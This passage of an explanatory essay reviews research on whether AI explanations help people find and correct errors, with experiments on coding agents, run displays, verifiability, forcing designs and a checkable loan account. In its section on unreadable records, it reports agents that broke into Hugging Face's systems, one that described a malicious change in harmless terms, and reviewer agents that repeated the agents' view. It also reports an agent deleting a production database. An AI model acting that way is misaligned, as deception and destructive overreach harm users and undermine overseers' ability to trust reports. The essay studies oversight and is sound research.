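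The setting may also have hidden a difference in accuracy. Participants could use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which they could do equally well with either interface. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. A larger experiment in which people had less time might therefore find that the interface raises or lowers accuracy.

### Code that passes its tests

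Programmers who work with coding agents can run the agent's code as well as read about it. This should make oversight easier, but they still have to choose what to test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people make that choice. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code.

In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic tests but broke one of the requirements. In the remaining two, the defect made the tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had to get the code through the tests before handing it over. They were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

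People readily identified the visible failures, where a comment revealed the problem. They did much worse with the silent defects, finding and fixing 28 of 71. When they didn't fix the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were almost as confident as when they had fixed it.

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the provided example or testing a canceled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by a refund of the same amount would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with all the silent defects.

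| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. Almost everyone made some effort to check, so laziness can't explain most of the failures. In 23 cases, the largest group of failures, people checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work, and didn't test anything specific to the task. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may well repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its own work. In five other cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't understand what it meant.

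Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. People also fixed more defects in the second half of the experiment (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen how their earlier code had really performed. They didn't check more often than before, but they were better at recognizing a defect. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

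A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the effect still needs to be confirmed. If it holds, an agent that usually succeeds will keep making its overseer less careful.

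Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they didn't. An employer deciding which pieces of an agent's work need a second look might therefore learn more by asking "How carefully did you check this?" than "Are you sure it's right?" But the ratings worked best for comparing tasks done by the same person, and were a poor guide to which people were more thorough.

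The experiment didn't compare different accounts of the agent's work, so it can't show whether a story would have helped or hurt. The results also depend on the particular defects, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and only 8% in another. The experiment does show what an account would have to do to help. For example, a step-by-step story of how the agent wrote the billing code would be useful if it prompted the reader to ask about refunds, but ending it with "all tests passed" would give her another reason not to ask.

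### Understanding a run without finding its errors

Better displays can help people understand what an agent did. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a program that presents a run as an activity feed, a timeline and a list of files, among other views. Eight people viewed one run with AgentGUI and another with the agent's standard dashboard, and answered questions about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time and which files it had produced.

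With AgentGUI, participants answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% with the dashboard, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. The gain in accuracy depends partly on one person who scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

Both figures measure comprehension, not the detection of errors. The researchers wrote the questions and told participants where to look for the answers, so that unfamiliarity with either display wouldn't distort the results. That was sensible for comparing displays, but an overseer has to work out which questions to ask. Someone who can quickly find out how long an agent spent on the billing code may never think to ask how that code handles refunds.

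*From Review to Reuse* offers some evidence on when understanding a run helps people judge it. Participants who saw a finished run as a diagram of its workflow remembered significantly more of the agent's main steps than those who saw it as a chat. The diagram more clearly helped participants judge the result when the error was visible in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent mistook a fictional place in a job applicant's CV for a real European location. A diagram can show that the agent checked the location, but the step looks the same whether the check was right or wrong.

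### Records that nobody can read in full

The runs in these experiments were short enough for a person to read in full. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, many of which were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

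Two million tokens of ordinary English is about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 65 working years. A 500-word summary of one transcript would contain one word for every 3,000 in the original. No style of writing can make up for leaving out that much, so what the reader learns depends almost entirely on who chose the summary's contents and how.

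The investigators had to leave much of this choice to other AI agents, whose reports alone ran to well over a thousand pages. They spot-checked these reports where they could. They found that the reviewing agents made errors, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to a Hugging Face project a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An independent narrator can therefore pass on an agent's own version of events, much as a summary of the pizza log would have passed on the third item. METR also points out that the investigators could not have done the work in the time available without AI assistance, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of the record unread.

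Ordinary users face a smaller version of the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents, counting chatbots and voice assistants as agents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38, users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One person asked an agent to tidy a computer desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Because the paper covers only publicly reported cases, its counts can't show how common such failures are.

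Some failures happen too quickly for any account to prevent them. In another of these cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in roughly nine seconds. The company could have used an accurate report to decide what to repair, but only after the data was gone. Asking for approval before each step gives people a chance to intervene, but Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which constant requests lead users to stop paying attention to what they approve. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

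## Explanation designs that make errors easier to find and correct

Suppose an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. To check the claim, a person has to solve the maze herself, and then she no longer needs the system. If the system also draws its route, she only has to trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Following a route takes less work than finding one, so the drawing helps even if it doesn't show how the system found the route.

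Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses a maze like this to argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. It reviews 29 tests from earlier research to see whether people and the system together did better than either alone. Together they did better in all five tests where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

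In one of the 21 failures, which concerned lending, the explanations were feature attributions. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom help. A system can give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer, so nothing alerts the reader. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and a reader who notices may reject the answer.

Whether people check also depends on what checking costs them. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose experiments included mazes, treat it as a choice. As *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes their account, people check when the effort is smaller than the expected cost of accepting a wrong answer. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). A simple way to write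 the choice is that checking is worthwhile when:

cost of checking < chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of missing one

Suppose a scoring model is wrong in 10% of cases, a check catches 80% of its errors, and a missed error takes an hour to put right. The check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8, minutes per case, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If the model is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit falls to about 29 seconds. The more accurate the system, the quicker a check has to be before people will bother with it. In lending, much of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant, so an employee who considers only her own time will check too little.

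### Objections to the verification argument

The argument is nearly true by definition, since an explanation that lets people recognize wrong answers will help them reject those answers. It is informative only if researchers can tell in advance which explanations allow verification, and Fok and Weld made that judgment about experiments whose results were already known. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they classified written explanations of logical-reasoning questions as not allowing verification, although a reader can test each step against the passage, as students in the law-school experiment could.

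Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that an explanation can improve decisions even if it doesn't let people verify any of them. For example, if the bank employee learned that the scoring model is often wrong about self-employed people, she still couldn't verify a particular refusal, but she would know when to give her own judgment more weight.

They also prove a limit on what explanations can add. Imagine an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how applicants' records and the model's predictions relate to who repays. For this reasoner:

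best performance with record, prediction and explanation = best performance with record and prediction

The two are equal because a program computed the explanation from the record and the prediction, so it contains no new information. It can benefit a real person only by helping her use information she already had. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in outside evidence, such as a bank statement the model never received. That evidence could help even an ideal reasoner.

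Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI, a kind of explanation that Fok and Weld class as unverifiable, raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the control, highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may have come from persuasion or closer attention, so the experiment is not good evidence that unverifiable explanations help.

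Fok and Weld acknowledge further limits. A check may work in only one direction. For example, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. In many tasks, nobody can verify the answer at all. Two loan applicants with identical records may receive the same recommendation, but one repays and the other defaults. The employee can't tell from their records which recommendation to reject.

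They also limit their argument to single decisions, where they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. Their argument doesn't cover explanations meant for repairing a system.

### Explanations tied to evidence

The most direct way to make a claim checkable is to put the evidence beside it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations presented alongside evidence with 208 people. Each participant saw eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

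One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Both explanations were short prose texts that quoted the evidence. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
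| Used wrong verdicts (overreliance) | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Discrimination | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. This is a better result than in many experiments, where fluent explanations increased overreliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations built from quoted evidence make a flawed argument easier to notice, and some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic this way.

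The experiment can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance, because everyone had access to it. Testing that would require a group that read the explanations without the documents. The explanations didn't improve discrimination, and people who read them were less likely to open all the documents. That seems to have done no harm here, but it could if an explanation quoted its evidence selectively, a risk that Warren and colleagues raise.

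Placing the documents on the screen probably mattered. Only three of the 208 participants never opened one, whereas in an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people clicked on links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The answers with links were still associated with less overreliance, perhaps because people learned something from the names of the sources. Similarly, the employee is more likely to compare a story with the applicant's record if the entries appear beside the sentences than if she has to open another program.

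Rewriting an explanation without adding evidence seems to do little. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had language models judge whether answers were right, with and without the reasoning that came with them. They divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judge had assessed it correctly without the reasoning. Their score is the average share of correct judgments across the groups once the judge has the reasoning:

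verifiability = ¼ × (right answer, judged correctly before + right answer, misjudged before + wrong answer, judged correctly before + wrong answer, misjudged before)

A judge who accepts every answer scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones. The average is 0.5 however accurate the system is, so the judge gets no credit for the system's right answers.

Zhu and colleagues rewrote the reasoning as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in simpler language. On school arithmetic problems, every rewrite lowered the score for all three models they tested, by up to 0.08. Two other methods added information. For mathematics, a language model compared the reasoning with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones,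 which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

These gains are modest, and the judges were language models. The marks are verdicts from another AI system, so a judge could improve just by following them. The only human data come from 19 students, who assessed mathematical answers correctly 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The students could already do the mathematics and learned little from the reasoning that they couldn't work out themselves. Simplifying the story about the refused loan would probably help the employee less than having another program compare it with the record.

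### Arguments for both sides and statements of doubt

Jurors usually hear rival stories. A narrator could give the employee one too by also arguing for approval, on the grounds that the applicant wants a small sum, owns property and has kept up his repayments. Reading both stories would at least show her that the same record supports another interpretation.

Chenglei Si and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with people checking factual claims. When a language model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, people relied less on the model when it was wrong than they did when it gave a one-sided explanation. But they didn't do significantly better than people who read passages from a search engine. The passages provided evidence, whereas people given the two-sided explanation still had to work out which argument was factually correct.

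The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues includes a less favorable result. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and some saw highlighted words that supported each answer. Compared with showing the AI's answer and confidence, the highlights left accuracy unchanged for book reviews and lowered it by 2 points for beer reviews. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so the highlights could add little. Highlighted words also give much less of an argument than prose does.

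Stating uncertainty takes up less space than a second argument, but it can also mislead people. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts would be sensible if the stated certainty were informative, but it didn't help here because the researchers had balanced certainty across correct and incorrect verdicts.

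Zhu and colleagues reworded a model's least confident answers to sound unsure, varying the share they reworded from none to all. If low confidence had marked the wrong answers, hedging only some answers should have worked best. But in most settings, hedging all of them or none worked best, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. Steyvers and colleagues got more encouraging results from matching words to confidence, but they used models whose internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A bank should therefore test whether its model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before displaying it.

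### Deciding before the system does

Another approach is to have the employee decide on the loan before she sees the model's refusal, so the story can't shape her first reading of the record. Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI was right about that ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient, based on 199 people.

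| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, though people with no AI did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people with a forcing design were correct about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. This lower accuracy offset some of the gain from correcting the AI's errors.

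The table combines all three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first, although it is often cited as evidence for it. The designs didn't differ significantly from one another, and the experiment was too small to rank them confidently. The drop in overreliance was significant only for identifying the ingredient, not for the complete replacement. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking.

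Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. It also describes an experiment in which people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than those who got no explanation. Showing the complete solution was more effective still, which fits the verification argument, since a partial solution is harder to check than a complete one.

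Making a judgment first doesn't remove the system's influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue both on their own and with an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own figure had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The experts' estimates moved towards the AI's whether this made them better or worse. Some influence is reasonable when the AI is good, but the experts should have relied on it less when it was wrong.

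Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and keep the two judgments apart. A person and the AI decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *p* that of the AI, in a task with two options. If their errors are independent:

accuracy = *h* × *p* + [*h* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *h*) × *p*] × *h*

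With *h* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.8, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7, or about 83%, slightly better than the AI alone. The first person disagrees with 70% of the AI's errors, and the second confirms the correction in 70% of those cases, so the pair correct 49% of the errors. The method requires a second opinion in 38% of all cases. If people are right less often (*h* = 0.6), accuracy falls to about 74%, which is worse than leaving the decision to the AI. The formula also overestimates accuracy if the same cases tend to be hard for both people and AI systems.

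Across ten existing data sets, including medical diagnoses and misinformation, this procedure did better than the usual one, in which people receive the AI's advice. It also did better in almost all comparisons where the AI had explained its advice. Berger and colleagues think this is because people cannot tell good advice from bad. If they are right, a bank may catch more errors by withholding the story from the employee until she has decided.

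Every forcing design takes time. A 30-second delay on each of 40 refusals adds 20 minutes to a working day, and employees may learn to spend the delays on their phones. Well-chosen questions may be less of a burden. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Questions about what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel more demanding. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but those questions worked less well. Asking both kinds was no better.

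### From noticing a failure to fixing it

Correcting a fault can be much harder than noticing it, because a person has to locate the fault and have some way of changing what the system does. A bystander can easily see that a stalled robot has failed, for example, but may have no idea what to do about it.

In 2021, Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova compared different explanations to learn what people without technical training need to know when a household robot fails to fetch an object. In an invented example, the robot could report only the failed action ("I could not pick up the cup"). It could also add the circumstances ("because the milk carton is in front of it"), the steps it had already completed ("I found the cup and moved to the table"), or both.

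Explanations that included both the circumstances and the history helped people most in identifying the failure and a solution. The history shows which step went wrong, and the circumstances point to a remedy, such as moving the carton. This is one of the better results for narrative explanation in the strict sense, since the most useful version described events in order, with a cause and a goal. However, that version also contained more information than the others, so a plain list of the same facts might have worked equally well.

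The researchers wrote the first explanations by hand, knowing why the robot had failed. They then trained a neural network of the same general type as the Frogger one to generate similar explanations. The generated explanations worked as well as the handwritten ones, even in an office that wasn't in the training data. A robot that misjudges its surroundings would still suggest the wrong remedy. If a dirty camera kept it from detecting the cup, it might report that there was no cup on the table.

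Later systems try to diagnose a failure from the robot's record. REFLECT, which Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song presented in 2023, summarizes what a robot saw, heard and did. A language model uses the summary to propose a cause, and a planning program uses that cause to write a new plan for the robot to try. Whether the new plan works is a practical test of the story of the robot's actions, but the test involves no human overseer. A retry may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the proposed cause, and not every action can be repeated safely.

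### Changing the reasons a model uses

Explanatory debugging lets people correct a system more directly. In the version that Todd Kulesza and colleagues published in 2015, a program classified messages as being about hockey or baseball and showed which words had influenced each prediction. Users could change how much a word counted, and the program updated its predictions.

Suppose a program sorts messages by adding up word weights, where a positive total means hockey and a negative total means baseball. In an example with invented numbers, a message contains "season", weighted +0.9, and "pitcher", weighted −0.6. The total is +0.3, so the program files the message under hockey. A user who knows that both sports have seasons sets the weight of "season" to zero. The total becomes −0.6, and the message moves to baseball. Many other messages containing "season" may move too, because the user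 has changed the rule and not just one label.

Kulesza and colleagues found that this approach increased participants' understanding of the program by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as quickly as people who used a traditional learning system. Participants could correct the program through its explanations because these displayed the weights it used to make predictions. Changing a SHAP value in a table, by contrast, doesn't change the scoring model. Neither does editing GPT-4's story about the loan, which is one step further removed from the model.

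People can still edit models with visible parts this way. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. A doctor who trusted the model might have sent patients with asthma home. These patients really had died less often, probably because hospitals treated them more intensively. The scoring model's penalty for prompt repayment could have a similar origin in the data. Because Caruana's model added up a separate effect for each input, doctors could see the effect of asthma and remove it. In 2022, Zijie Wang and colleagues presented GAM Changer, a tool for editing such models. Physicians had begun to use it on models that predict the risks of pneumonia and sepsis. Its formal evaluation involved only seven data scientists, who found the tool easy to use, so it provides little evidence about whether people's edits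 improve a model.

Edits can also do harm, because a change prompted by one unusual applicant affects everyone the model scores. Someone has to test the change on past cases before it takes effect. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle that users should be able to undo their changes.

People may also believe they have corrected a system when they haven't. In experiments published by Alison Smith-Renner and colleagues in 2020, participants expected a model to improve over time whether or not they had given it feedback. They found explanations of a poor model frustrating when they had no way to respond. A bank employee who overrules ten refusals that a model made for the same bad reason may assume that it has learned from her, even though her decisions changed only the applicants' files.

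With language models, an assumption is often the easiest thing to edit. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, an AI divided data-analysis tasks into smaller goals and assumptions that users could change, which made them better able to verify and steer the results. The specification summaries for AI agents also listed assumptions, but in a finished run the user could only read them. If she had been able to replace the assumed $20 youth ticket price with the true one before the agent did the arithmetic, she could have corrected the answer as soon as she noticed the assumption.

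### The refused loan as a checkable account

These findings suggest a different way to write the story of the refused loan. The version below uses the facts in the applicant's record, but the scores and effects are invented, and so is the bank's rule of approving applicants who score at least 0.50. An effect is the SHAP value of an entry.

> The model scored this application 0.35 and refused it. The average applicant scores 0.70. A man of 27 asked for 750 DM for his education. His account is overdrawn (recorded balance: below 0 DM; effect −0.20). He has no job, which the model counted twice (employment history: unemployed, −0.08; occupation: unemployed, −0.04). He has little saved (savings: less than 100 DM, −0.08). He owns property, which helped him (property: real estate, +0.05), but rents his home (housing: rent, −0.02). He has repaid his existing credit on time, and this counted against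 him (existing credits: paid back duly till now, −0.04). The model may treat existing credit as a sign of debt, but this is an inference and has not been tested. The story above leaves out foreign-worker status (−0.02), sex (−0.01), marital status (+0.02) and all other entries (+0.07 together). When tested with a positive balance and everything else the same, the application scored 0.58 and the model approved it.

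This is still a narrative, though a less elegant one. Ordinary software should copy the values and effects into it, and the language model should write only the words around them. Otherwise the model could misquote the record and then appear to confirm its own mistake.

The effects total −0.35, and adding them to the starting value of 0.70 must give the score of 0.35. If the narrator had written that low savings raised the score by 0.08 instead of lowering it by 0.08, the total would be off by 0.16, and a program could reject the draft before anyone read it. The score for the tested change has to come from running the scoring model again. Removing the overdraft's −0.20 would suggest a score of 0.55, but the model gives 0.58, because SHAP values are averages.

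| Fault | What the account shows | Can the employee catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator writes "their own house" | "Housing: rent" beside the claim | Yes, by comparing the two |
| The narrator reverses an effect | A total that doesn't match the score | Yes, and software can do it for her |
| The model counts unemployment twice | Both entries | Yes |
| The model penalizes prompt repayment | The penalty, with no reason that makes it sound normal | Yes, if she knows enough about lending to object |
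| The narrator invents a cause | A label saying that nobody has tested it | She knows to doubt it, but needs a new test to settle it |
| Someone typed the wrong savings into the record | The wrong figure, faithfully repeated | No, she needs a bank statement |
| Unemployment counts more when the account is overdrawn | One average effect for each entry | No, she needs more runs of the model |
| Other entries stand in for nationality | A small effect for foreign-worker status | No, the bank has to compare many applicants |
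| The applicant would have repaid | Nothing | No, nobody can know this yet |

The account exposes most of GPT-4's errors in the original story, because they were mismatches between the record and the prose. It is much less useful for finding errors in the record itself. A neat row of matching values might even make readers less likely to suspect a typing error, as the green check marks may have done for users of the AI agent.

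It also lets the employee respond to each fault differently. If the narrator's text is wrong, she can have it corrected, though this changes nothing for the applicant. If an entry is wrong, she can correct it and run the model again. If she objects to the penalty for prompt repayment, she can ask for another tested change, with no existing credit on the record, and send the result to the people who maintain the model. In the meantime, she can overrule this refusal.

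Nobody has tested this account on bank employees. A fair experiment would plant one fault of each kind in a set of applications. Some employees would get the original style of story, some the checkable account, and some a plain table with the same values and tested change. Researchers would record which faults employees found, what they did about them and how long they took. If employees did as well with the table as with the account, the narrative would be adding reading time without helping them find or correct faults.
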